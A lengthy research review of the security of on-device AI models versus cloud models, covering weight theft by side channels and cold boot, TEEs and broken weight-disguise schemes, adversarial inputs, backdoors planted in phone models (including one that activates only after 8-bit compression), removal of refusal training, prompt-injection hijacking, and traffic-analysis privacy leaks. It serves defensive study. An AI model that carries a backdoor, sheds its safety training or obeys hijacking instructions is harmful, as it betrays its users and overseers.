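The gap between 5,000 traces for a working copy of the 8-layer network and more than 150,000 for an exact one comes largely from the same rounding. If two neighbouring weights nearly always produce the same total, the attacker can't tell which is right, but choosing the wrong one barely changes the output. Qaiss and colleagues altered one weight by the smallest possible step and found that more than 80% of the running totals were identical again after a few further additions. Replacing negative values with zero removes other errors, because a wrong negative value and the right one both become zero. If an input is always zero, the attacker can't recover its weight but doesn't need it, because that weight never affects the output.

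Batina and colleagues were right that an approximate copy of a model is good enough for someone trying to steal it. Some errors in the copy are large, but a few of these are easy to repair. The copied 8-layer network performed worse with 6,000 and 7,000 traces than with 5,000, because the attack had reversed the sign of all the weights for one of its ten outputs. An attacker can find the output that is always wrong by testing the copy on a few labelled images, then fix it by reversing the signs again.

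A partial copy also has some value, because an attacker who recovers the early layers can keep them and train the rest with less labelled data than training a whole network from scratch would take. An attack like BarraCUDA's would therefore be more useful than recovering two layers might seem, if those layers are accurate.

### What real noise does

Qaiss and colleagues then added noise. A small amount raised the number of traces needed to make a working copy of the 8-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. Doubling the noise raised it to about 400,000, and after another doubling, 800,000 traces were not enough.

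Real noise is far greater than that. They estimated it by simulating BarraCUDA's attack and adjusting the noise until the simulated success rate matched the real one. The resulting noise had a standard deviation of 850, while the number of flipped bits in a 16-bit number can only range from 0 to 16.

A rough calculation shows why the attack needs millions of traces. If each of the 16 digits has an even chance of flipping, the number of flips has a standard deviation of 2, so the correct guess has a correlation with the signal of about 2/850, or 0.0024. With n traces, a wrong guess typically reaches a correlation of about 1/√n by chance. BarraCUDA had about 35,000 candidates for each weight, and the correct one needs a correlation perhaps four or five times that chance level to stand out. That takes roughly 3 to 4.5 million traces, and more when the strongest wrong candidate is a close neighbour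 of the correct value.

In the recreated attack, the simulated attacker had the true values of all the earlier weights at each step, as in BarraCUDA, and recovered 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's exactly. Qaiss and colleagues then tested a trained EfficientNet with the same noise and 12.24 million traces, but made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses. It recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second's, too few to continue to the rest of the network. Because they changed both the weights and the attacker's access to true values, it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the drop.

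This finding is not conclusive, because the noise estimate comes from one measurement setup and Kraken has since shown that predicting power use more accurately can cut the number of traces at least tenfold. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better measurement alone will be enough to steal a whole network, and think new techniques are needed.

For edge AI, the more important gap is that they tested only floating-point networks. Many edge devices use whole numbers to save memory and power, and Google's Edge TPU accepts only 8-bit weights, according to *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025). Adding whole numbers involves no rounding as long as the total fits in its storage cell, so one of the two obstacles largely disappears. The seven-layer network in CSI NN used 8-bit numbers. On the Jetson Orin Nano, though, 8-bit weights caused a different difficulty because the chip adds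 four products at a time. Past the first layer, BarraCUDA's attacker would have faced about 4 billion combinations for each group of four weights. Theft by measurement looks realistic for small whole-number networks on simple chips, but nobody seems to have shown it for a complete network on faster ones.

### Copying the memory instead

A thief who holds the device has cheaper options: copying the model file or, if it is encrypted, reading the decrypted copy from memory.

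*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) used a cold-boot attack to try to copy a model from the memory of a Raspberry Pi. The Pi, a cheap single-board computer, fed models to an Intel plug-in accelerator. Memory chips normally lose their contents when the power goes off, but this happens more slowly when they are very cold. The researchers chilled the memory, restarted the computer with their own software and copied what was still there.

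The researchers ran the attack 100 times on each of six small image networks. They recovered the structure every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%, and the copies lost at most 0.5% of the original's accuracy. The encryption in Intel's software made no difference. The attack depends on low temperatures. About 99.96% of the data survived at −30 °C, but only 62% survived at −10 °C. In a test with error rates typical of older cold-boot attacks, the copies lost up to 70% of their accuracy, but retraining them on similar images restored most of it.

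Won and colleagues put the cost of their equipment at under $10, against $10,000 to $100,000 for the electromagnetic measurements in CSI NN. More importantly, copying ten million weights out of memory is hardly more work than copying ten thousand, because the thief reads them all at once instead of inferring each from the ones before. The network's depth, rounding and uninformative data don't hinder the copying either.

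Measurement is therefore a poor guide to how exposed a model on an edge device is. A thief needs it only if they can't get at the file or the memory and can't make do with an imitation trained on the model's answers. It may still be worthwhile for some thieves. Kraken points out that if a company has fine-tuned a public model by changing only a small set of weights, the attacker needs only that set. Extracting each weight would still take a good deal of work, and the paper does not demonstrate such a theft.

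A customer of a cloud service can't hold a probe to the provider's processors, so this part of the risk does depend on where the model runs. But shared hardware has its own side channels. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), describes attacks in which one tenant of a cloud machine learns about another tenant's model by timing the machine's caches or watching the graphics processor switch between jobs. Several of these attacks recovered a network's structure without any physical access. Someone who works in the data centre could in principle attach a probe, but according to *BarraCUDA*, a large graphics processor would probably require more equipment, perhaps with several probes recording at once.

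Intel responded to Won and colleagues by recommending secure hardware enclaves, a form of trusted execution environment. Cheap host computers do not always have them.

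## Tests of secure hardware and disguised weights

Encrypting a model's file does not protect the model from someone who controls the device's operating system, because the model has to be decrypted to run. Homomorphic encryption would avoid the decryption by calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes it as often too slow for language models.

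*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracted encrypted models from the memory of running Android apps. In a pilot test, an existing extraction tool failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some extracted files lacked descriptions of their inputs and outputs, and some apps used decryption functions that the tool did not recognise. The team filled in the missing descriptions by recording the app's function calls while the model ran, but did not solve the problem of unrecognised decryption functions. An app that uses its own decryption function may therefore at least slow a thief down.

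### The whole model in a TEE

Decrypted weights are safer in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which on phones is usually Arm's TrustZone. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal side, which runs Android or a similar system, and a secure side, which runs its own very small operating system. The hardware blocks the normal side from reading the secure side's memory. Designers built the secure side for programs smaller than a language model.

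In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the use of TrustZone to protect Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model that takes up 8 GB with 8-bit weights. Phones have at most 24 GB of memory, so permanently reserving 8 GB would leave too little for other apps. Claiming the memory only when the user sends a prompt delays the model's start by 11.6 seconds. Freeing a single continuous block of memory takes up to 4.2 seconds of that, because TrustZone can protect only a few continuous regions. Starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, decryption takes 0.9, and reading the model file from storage takes most of the rest. The secure side also had no access to the NPU, the chip's accelerator for neural networks, so processing a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds.

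Their system hides most of the loading time by loading and decrypting later layers while the device computes the early ones, which works because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. Afterwards it frees the memory starting from the last layer, which keeps the remaining block unbroken and leaves the early layers ready for the next question. To share the NPU, the team moved only about 1,000 of its driver's roughly 60,000 lines of code into the secure side, because any bug there would be dangerous. Those lines start each job. The normal side still handles scheduling, and the secure side checks each job before it runs.

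On a small test board, the first word of an answer took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than with an unprotected model loaded from storage, and later words came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model that stays in memory, the overhead before the first word was much larger for short chat prompts, at 2.5 to 3.7 times. *ASGARD*, another design that brings the accelerator inside the TEE on existing Arm chips, reports almost no slowdown while the model runs.

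These tests measured speed, while the case for TZ-LLM's security rests on an analysis of what an attacker who controls the operating system could try. The analysis leaves out physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. A thief who chilled the memory chips, as Won and colleagues did with a Raspberry Pi, might therefore still get the weights. The system should stop a malicious app or a curious owner who has unlocked the phone's software, and those threats are probably more common.

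### Part of the model in a TEE

Most earlier designs assumed a TEE with no accelerator. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model there can make it 50 times slower. Researchers therefore proposed keeping only part of the model in the TEE and running the rest on the ordinary graphics processor, where the device's owner can read it. Some designs hide the last layers, some the first layers, and some a random selection from the middle. One hides the 1% of weights with the largest values. Another hides the simple steps between the big matrix multiplications and disguises the weights used in those multiplications.

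All of these defenses assume that the exposed part of the model is of little use by itself. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption. Most models on devices start as a public model that a company then fine-tunes on private data. In the test, the attacker downloads the public model, combines it with the exposed weights, and trains the result on the device's answers, using less than 1% as much data as the company did.

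The stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE hid everything. With no protection, the figure was 4.24. By that measure, the exposed part gave the attacker 85% to 90% of the benefit of the whole model. The designs did little better at protecting the training data. Attacks that guess whether a particular record was in that data were 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate against these designs as against a fully hidden model, compared with 1.36 times for an unprotected one.

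The splits fail because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so no small part holds all the private information. Hiding more of the model helps, but the amount needed varied so much between models and datasets that a developer would have to test each case to find it. Zhang and colleagues' design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves the public model unchanged outside the TEE and trains small private additions that stay inside. Their attacks did no better against TEESlice than against a fully hidden model, and it needed less than a tenth of the computation of the older splits. A company that has already trained its model in the usual way would have to retrain it to use TEESlice.

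### Disguised weights

The other approach is to expose the weights only in disguised form. The TEE shuffles the columns of a weight matrix and multiplies each by a secret number before sending the matrix to the graphics processor. It then puts the results back in the right order and divides out the secret numbers. For an n-by-n matrix, restoring the results takes roughly n steps per input, compared with n² for the multiplication itself.

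Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) broke this kind of disguise in *Game of Arrows* by comparing the directions of weight columns with those in the public model. A column is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Scaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction either, so each private column still points almost the same way as its public original.

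Suppose a public model has the columns A = (3, 4) and B = (4, −1), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4.2) and (3.9, −1.1). The TEE swaps the two columns, halves the first and doubles the second. The attacker calculates the cosine of the angle between each disguised column and each public one. The cosine is 1 when the columns point the same way.

| Disguised column | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
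|---|---|---|
| (7.8, −2.2) | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| (1.55, 2.1) | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The match is obvious, and a wrong match by chance is even less likely with real columns, which have hundreds of numbers. The attacker then estimates the lengths from the public model and corrects them with a little training. Against five published disguises, the attacker's copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made with query access alone, compared with 1.70 times for copies made from the undisguised weights.

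The same team proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which also adds a multiple of one secret arrow, v, to every column:

disguised column i = p(i)w(i) + q(i)v

Here w(i) is the true column, and p(i) and q(i) are secret numbers. The formula changes each column's direction, which defeats the matching attack almost completely. The TEE can still undo the change with little computation, because it needs to multiply the input by v only once. The team argued that recovering the weights would require solving "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

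A year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) showed that ArrowCloak's security argument runs the wrong way. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving the learning with errors problem, one must show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. The ArrowCloak team had shown only that their equation could be written in a similar form.

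Liu and colleagues also broke the scheme in practice. Every column contains a multiple of the same arrow v, so an attacker can find v's direction with a standard calculation on the whole matrix, then remove the part of each column that lies along it. In a model with columns of 768 numbers, this removes only one of 768 directions, and what remains is enough to match the columns with those of the public model. The attack found 99.92% to 100% of the matches without querying the device. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

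An obvious response is to add more secret arrows. With 64 of them, a copied sentiment classifier still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, about chance for a test with two possible answers. But the TEE then has to remove 512 arrows from every result. For a layer of 768 by 768 weights, that takes about 2 × 768 × 512, or 786,000, multiplications per input row. Running the layer itself takes 590,000, so it would take less computation to skip the disguise and run the layer inside the TEE.

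In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why these repairs keep failing. The published lightweight schemes they examined use only four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, altering a few scattered weights, and adding a mask built from a few vectors. Any combination of these operations fits one general formula, so a single attack can target all the schemes. The researchers ran this attack on ten model-task pairs, using language models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

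| Protection | What it does to the exposed weights | Average accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 91.1% |
| NNSplitter | Alters a few scattered weights | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a mask made from a few arrows | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales columns | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles columns | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Shuffles, scales and adds a mask | 90.3% |
| All four operations | Everything above | 90.0% |
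| Whole model hidden | Exposes none | 62.5% |

LoRO's failure illustrates how little a buyer can learn from a scheme's own tests. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) had reported a delay of 1.49 times, compared with 112 times for running everything in a TEE, and almost no benefit to a thief.

Changing the secret numbers often, which is good practice with encryption keys, can weaken these disguises. Each change gives the attacker another version of the same weights under a new mask, and Zhou and colleagues' attack compares at least four such versions to separate the mask from the weights.

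They propose a stronger disguise that also mixes columns and rows together. It reduced the average accuracy of stolen copies to 62.2%, the same level as with a fully hidden model, and took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. But they tested it only with the attack they had already built, not one adapted to the new disguise, and ArrowCloak also looked safe until someone designed an attack for it.

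### A heavier disguise

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) reports that disguises with security guarantees are slow, because the graphics processor must repeatedly communicate with the TEE, and that fast disguises are insecure. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by keeping the data disguised throughout the model.

Amulet multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by large random matrices, so that each disguised weight depends on many original ones. Undoing this after each layer would take as much computation as the layer itself, so Amulet chooses random matrices that cancel between layers. If the disguised input is PXQ₀ and the disguised first layer is Q₀⁻¹WQ₁, their product is PXWQ₁, which is the correct output XW disguised in the form the next layer needs. The TEE handles only the original input and the final answer.

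This works for multiplication, but the simple steps between layers, such as replacing negative values with zero, give wrong results on mixed values. Amulet therefore expands the data into a larger matrix in which the true values are shuffled and scaled but no longer mixed, applies the step, and then mixes the values again. That takes extra time and storage. On a laptop, protected models ran 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than unprotected ones, but 8 to 9 times faster than models run entirely inside the TEE. ResNet-50, an image network, grew from 90 MB to 266 MB.

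Mao and colleagues argue that an attacker learns nothing about the weights, however many queries they make. But their proof treats each layer separately, even though layers share random matrices. In their formulas for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, an attacker can multiply two disguised matrices from the same block and get N⁻¹(W₁W₂)N, where N is a random matrix and W₁ and W₂ are true weights. Whatever N is, the diagonal entries of that product have the same sum as those of W₁W₂. The attacker therefore learns at least one exact fact about the hidden weights, which a perfect disguise would not allow. The leak is small, and no one has tested whether someone with the public model could use it to learn more. Amulet was not among the schemes that Zhou and colleagues attacked.

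### Proof of ownership after a theft

A watermark lets an owner recognise a stolen model. *THEMIS* is a tool that lets app stores add one to the model in an app. It takes the model out, edits some weights so that a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image, produces a chosen answer, and puts the model back. This is technically a backdoor, installed on the owner's behalf. If a suspicious app appears later, the store can test whether the trigger produces the same answer.

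Huang and colleagues watermarked the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. Their tool has to extract a working model before it can mark it, so outsiders could take the models from at least 81% of those apps. The watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it helps only if the owner can query the stolen copy, as when a rival developer uses it in an app. Someone who wants the weights in order to design attacks can keep the copy where the owner can't query it.

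### Release to approved machines

A maker can also use attestation to withhold usable weights until it has verified what a device is running. In Amulet, the maker's server checks the TEE's signed report and then sets up a key with the TEE. The TEE decrypts the downloaded model internally, so the operating system can access only the encrypted file.

Microsoft recommends this kind of release for edge AI in general, along with a check of provenance, meaning signed records of who built a file and how. Attestation checks the machine, which helps keep a genuine model off compromised hardware, but an approved machine can still load a poisoned model. The provenance check therefore covers the model and everything loaded with it. The protection also has to include the accelerator, because otherwise the host may be able to read the decrypted weights on their way there.

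A system can pass both checks and still be unsafe to use. A signature can show where a document came from, but the document may still contain instructions that hijack a model reading it. The hijacked model can then misuse any action it has permission to take, even if the machine runs only approved software. Attestation measures software, so it can also miss hardware tampering, for which Microsoft recommends physical controls. Attestation also depends on the key that signs its reports staying secret.

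### Physical attacks on server enclaves

In October 2025, researchers extracted such keys from servers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell server versions of TEEs, often called enclaves or confidential computing, which can cover an entire virtual machine or graphics processor. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim of these TEEs as protecting data even from an attacker with full control of the host. Such attackers include the cloud company.

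TEE.fail uses an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing between them. Server enclaves, unlike TrustZone, encrypt their memory, but SC Media reports that the encryption is deterministic. The same value written to the same address always has the same encrypted form, so an attacker can recognise repeated values and work back to secret keys. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs under $1,000, and the recovered keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with an attestation key can sign a false report that a machine is protected. The researchers used this to run AI work outside Nvidia's protection while making it appear protected. Two similar attacks on older memory had come out weeks earlier.

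The attacker has to open the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), must also have compromised the core of its operating system. Somebody who owns the server can meet both conditions without much difficulty. Intel and AMD don't plan to issue fixes. A company that relies on an attestation report when it sends its weights to a customer's premises is trusting the customer not to carry out the attack.

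In a data centre, the same attack requires physical access to the memory slots. The chips have the same weakness there as in edge devices, so the cloud's advantage comes from locked doors and control over staff. A model maker that rents servers from another company has to trust that company's physical security and staff. The enclave was supposed to make such trust unnecessary, but it cannot fully replace it.

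## Experiments on what an attacker can do with a copied model

An attacker who copies a model from one device can use it to work out how to fool other devices running the same model. Cloud customers can also attack a model, with queries alone, so the copy matters only to the extent that it makes the attack easier. Few experiments measure this directly. Most compare an attacker who has the weights with one working from a similar public model, which probably exaggerates the advantage of having the weights.

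### Gradients with and without the weights

A classifier gives each possible answer a score. The gradient lists how fast a score changes as each number in the input changes, so an attacker who has it knows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to change that score.

Suppose a camera judges each picture from two features, a and b, and reports a person when this score is above zero:

s = 4a − 3b − 0.3

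A picture with a = 0.50 and b = 0.50 scores 0.20, so the camera reports a person. The gradient is (4, −3). If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.03, lowering a to 0.47 and raising b to 0.53 reduces the score the most. The score drops to −0.01, and the camera no longer reports a person. Lowering both features by 0.03 would have reduced the score only to 0.17.

This is the fast gradient sign method. In general form, the altered input is

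x′ = x + ε sign(∇J(x))

where J measures the model's error and ε limits the size of the change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a shift in each that nobody would notice can add up to a large change in the score. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate it each time. With the weights, an attacker gets the whole gradient from one backward pass through the network, at home and unobserved.

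A cloud customer has to estimate it. In the example, querying the model at (0.50, 0.50), (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) gives scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.17. Dividing the two changes by 0.01 gives 4 and −3, which is the exact gradient. Doing the same for a real picture, one number at a time, would take 150,529 queries per step. Attackers therefore change all the numbers at once, in random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimate:

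g = (1/m) Σ [(f(x + μu(i)) − f(x)) / μ] u(i)

Here f is the gap between the two highest scores, u(i) is one of m random directions, and μ is a small step. Other attacks try random changes without estimating the gradient and keep those that narrow the gap. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), one such attack, which adds square patches of noise, often needs only a few dozen queries.

These methods need the scores. If the service returns only its final answer, the attacker in the example sees "person" three times and learns almost nothing. Attacks that use only answers take thousands of queries, so a provider can make its model much harder to fool by withholding the scores. It can also return distorted scores. Random noise doesn't help much because attackers can average it out, so Javeri and colleagues adjust the scores to make the estimated gradient point the wrong way. Their method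 never changes the top answer, so it shouldn't hinder attacks that use only answers. It also doesn't hinder someone who has the weights, because that person can calculate the true scores.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) directly compares attacks with and without access to a model's weights, although it tested a defended malware detector rather than an edge device. An attack that used gradients computed from the weights succeeded 31.5% of the time, with 38 queries on average. Of two query-only attacks, one succeeded 24.3% of the time with 2,847 queries, and the other 18.7% of the time with 1,923. Having the weights therefore made the attack somewhat more successful and reduced the number of queries by a factor of at least 50.

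A provider might notice thousands of nearly identical queries, but the number an attack needs varies widely between targets. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a literature review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes a query-only attack that fooled a different malware detector 99.12% of the time with an average of 77 queries, which a provider could easily miss.

### Attacks on phone models

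For several years, researchers who extracted models from Android apps couldn't calculate gradients on them, because TensorFlow Lite, the most common format, runs a model but doesn't support the backward pass. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, avoided this problem by finding the public model that a developer had started from and attacking that instead. They fooled all ten apps they tried, although only 23% of the altered images worked. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, trained closer substitutes and succeeded against 38 of 53 apps, including apps that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs.

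*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called REOM that removes the obstacle by converting a phone model into a format that supports gradients. For example, it turns 8-bit weights back into decimals and replaces phone-only operations with standard equivalents. Of 244 models taken from apps, existing tools could convert 16 and REOM converted 226. The other 18 contained custom or outdated operations that REOM couldn't match.

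The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues misleadingly lists this study under 244 models, with a success rate of 89.03% against 10.23% for "regular Black-Box techniques". Zhou and colleagues used the 244 models to test the conversion, but ran the attacks on nine image classifiers. Both percentages come from one of the nine, a general classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and they were obtained with image changes of different sizes. The attack with the converted copy reached 89.03% with changes of size 0.01, measured as the overall distance between the original and altered pictures. The other attack reached 10.23% with changes a hundred times larger.

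The same experiments include results for changes of equal size. The table gives the share of images that each attack caused the model to misclassify, for five of the models and on average across all nine.

| Model | Converted copy, size 0.01 | Substitute model, size 0.01 | Converted copy, size 1.0 | Substitute model, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.0% | 4.6% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 2.6% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
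| Birds | 56.0% | 1.3% | 99.5% | 27.7% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Average of all nine | 35.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 17.3% |

Having the copy helps an attacker greatly at either size, but 89% is the highest of the nine results for the smallest changes. Making a model give one particular wrong answer is harder. Attacks using the copy did this for at most 19% of images with changes of size 0.01, and for between 72% and nearly 100% with changes of size 1.0.

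None of these figures measures what a query-only attacker could have done. The substitute was a similar public model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves. They tried two query-only attacks, but with changes of size 15, and only to check that the converted models behaved like the originals. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that trained a substitute on an app's answers to many inputs and succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten real apps. The two studies tested different apps, so their results can't be compared exactly, but 10% is probably far too low an estimate of the success rate for an attacker who is willing to query the app.

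### From one device to the fleet

A maker usually installs the same model on every device of a given type, so an image file that fools one device's model will fool the rest. Cloud customers also share a model, so an input that fools it for one customer will usually fool it for the others. But an edge attacker can prepare the input in private, and a fleet of devices takes longer to repair than a cloud model.

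Common defences do little against an attacker who has the same model as the victim. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered inputs correctly, stopped none of the attacks. A network with random elements stopped at most 5.19% of attacks, and under 1% when the attacker could try ten times.

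Their own defence, VeilNN, gives each device a model with a different structure and different weights that performs the same task. An attacker with one device's version fooled the others 45.5% of the time. The defence lowered the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. An attacker who had the maker's original model succeeded 80% of the time, so the maker still has to guard one master copy, most likely in a data centre.

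A success rate of 45.5% is still high, and it may rise if the attacker buys more devices. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) expect varying the models to help less with each device captured, and they want tests to report how the attack's success rate changes with the number captured. They also note that varying the models does not help if the devices share a password or a firmware flaw. In 2021, hackers gained access to 150,000 live cameras made by Verkada, which ran AI on the cameras. The company had neglected strong passwords, encryption and network controls.

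### Whether the attacker controls the input

In their survey of attacks on phones, Huang and colleagues regard most adversarial attacks as impractical once an app is in use. The phone's owner normally decides what the camera sees, so even an attacker who has the model must either control the owner's input or persuade the owner to install a modified app.

This argument is convincing for a skin cancer app, because the patient takes the photograph and has no reason to sabotage it. It is less convincing for a doorbell camera or a car that reads road signs, because strangers can put things in front of both. The owner can also be the attacker, as when a fraudster tries to pass an identity check on their own phone. But a printed pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in poor light. The experiments with REOM and VeilNN gave the models altered image files directly, so their success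 rates are probably higher than an attacker would get with a sticker on a real sign.

Research on edge devices has largely neglected defences against these attacks. A review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences published between 2019 and 2025. Six of the attack papers concern adversarial inputs, but by the review's count none of the defence papers do. Half of the defence papers are about model theft.

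That zero understates what developers can use, although there does seem to be a shortage of defences built for devices. The review assigns each paper to one category according to its main technique, but it describes one of the defences, FakeNN, as meant to combat adversarial attacks as well as theft. Huang and colleagues say that several methods of disguising a model also make adversarial attacks harder. The review searched for papers that mention on-device models or similar terms, so it would miss general work on adversarial training that a phone developer could still use. VeilNN appeared after the review's cut-off date.

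The review also gives two totals for the papers it covers, 71 in the introduction and 61 (17 attack papers and 44 defence papers) in the account of how it selected them. The other ten are probably the earlier surveys it discusses separately, since there are ten of those.

### Changing the model on the device

An attacker who can replace a model doesn't need to search for its weak spots. DeepPayload, a 2021 attack that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, plants a backdoor by adding a small extra branch to a finished model, without needing any training data. The branch detected its trigger up to 93.5% of the time, and the attack worked on the models in 54 of 116 Android apps.

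Other researchers have rewritten a model's weights directly, including in Apple's model format. A 2023 attack instead changed the code that prepares images for the model, and it succeeded in 81.56% of 320 apps. Protecting the weights would not have prevented this attack, because it did not alter the model.

Signed updates and a check at start-up make it harder to get an altered app onto a victim's phone. Huang and colleagues describe one such check, MMGuard, which stops a model from running if its contents have changed. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about 0.4 seconds to their start-up time. However, the check is part of the app, so an attacker who can modify the app may be able to remove it.

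One attack in the same survey bypasses both protections with a backdoor that stays inactive at full precision and activates when the developer compresses the weights to 8 bits for a phone. A developer who tests only the full-precision model will miss the backdoor, then sign the compressed version and send it to every device.

Makers can also look for tampering by regularly sending each device test inputs with known answers. Oesch and colleagues warn that tests cannot rule out a trigger nobody has thought to try, and that a compromised device might detect the tests and answer them correctly. A cloud provider has the same difficulty with hidden triggers but far fewer machines to check.

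### Losing the safety training

Most camera models have no safety training, but developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests. When a language model is put on a device, the developer may accidentally damage this training by compressing the model, or someone who has the weights may deliberately remove it.

The evidence that compression accidentally makes models less likely to refuse harmful prompts is weak. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues gave ten harmful prompts to six small open-weight models, once at full precision and once with the weights compressed to 4 bits. One model, a version of Llama, seems to have been compressed in both runs, since it used the same amount of memory each time. Of the other five, one refused one fewer prompt after compression, two refused one more, and two did not change. With only ten prompts, differences this small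 could easily be due to chance.

The paper nevertheless presents the results as support for its argument that compression weakens safeguards. Its main example is Phi-3.5-mini, which refused two of the ten prompts before compression and three after, so compression can't be the reason it answered the other seven.

The test did not cover deliberately retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests, which is the more serious concern. A provider that hosts fine-tuning can inspect a customer's training data and withdraw a model that has stopped refusing, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's hardware. Running a language model on a phone adds much to this risk only if the weights are unpublished, because the phone may then be the easiest place to get them.

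## Experiments and traffic measurements on the privacy of local processing

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that edge data "may be less private". Copying a model mostly harms the company that made it, but this privacy risk falls on the people whose questions, messages and pictures the model handles. Their data can leak from the network, from a company that keeps a copy, or from the device itself.

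| Where | Who might get the data | Cloud AI | Fully local AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the network | Internet providers, employers, governments, others on the same Wi-Fi | Every question and answer crosses the network in encrypted form | Nothing crosses it unless the model uses the web |
| At a company | Staff, intruders, courts | The provider receives the content and may keep it | The company has no copy unless the software sends one |
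| On the device | Thieves, police, relatives, malware | Any saved files, and an account that may still be logged in | Any saved files, and traces of the computation |

### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a conversation with a cloud model but not their length, because it lengthens each message by a fixed amount. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so an eavesdropper sees a series of packet sizes and pauses. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an earlier attack that used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's answers and infer the topic of 53%.

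In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic of a conversation. They asked each of 28 cloud models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, repeating each question 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged).

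They also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, an attacker could catch 20% of those conversations with a precision of 100%. That projection is much less certain than it sounds. With recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the precision is

r / (r + 10,000f)

For four of the models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tried to catch half of the conversations. By the formula, a single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions, a fifth of the 11,716, would produce that drop. So "100%" probably means no false alarms in a test of that size. A detector with a true rate of one false alarm in 2,000 would have about a 31% chance of producing none in such a test, yet fewer than 4% of the conversations it flagged would be about money laundering. An eavesdropper who watches the same person over many conversations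 could do better, and McDonald and Bar Or found that more training data also helped.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. OpenAI and Microsoft add random padding to each piece of the answer. On one Microsoft-hosted model, the padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, although McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer practical at that level. Some other providers declined to fix the problem or never replied.

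A model that answers on the device avoids all this, but it loses the advantage if it searches the web. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that answer a question by visiting 70 to 140 websites. An internet provider can see which sites the computer contacts and when, even though it can't read the pages. From this alone, the researchers' attack recovered over 73% of the content of the user's prompts, by their own similarity measure. Over several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack still worked when they hid 40% of the visits.

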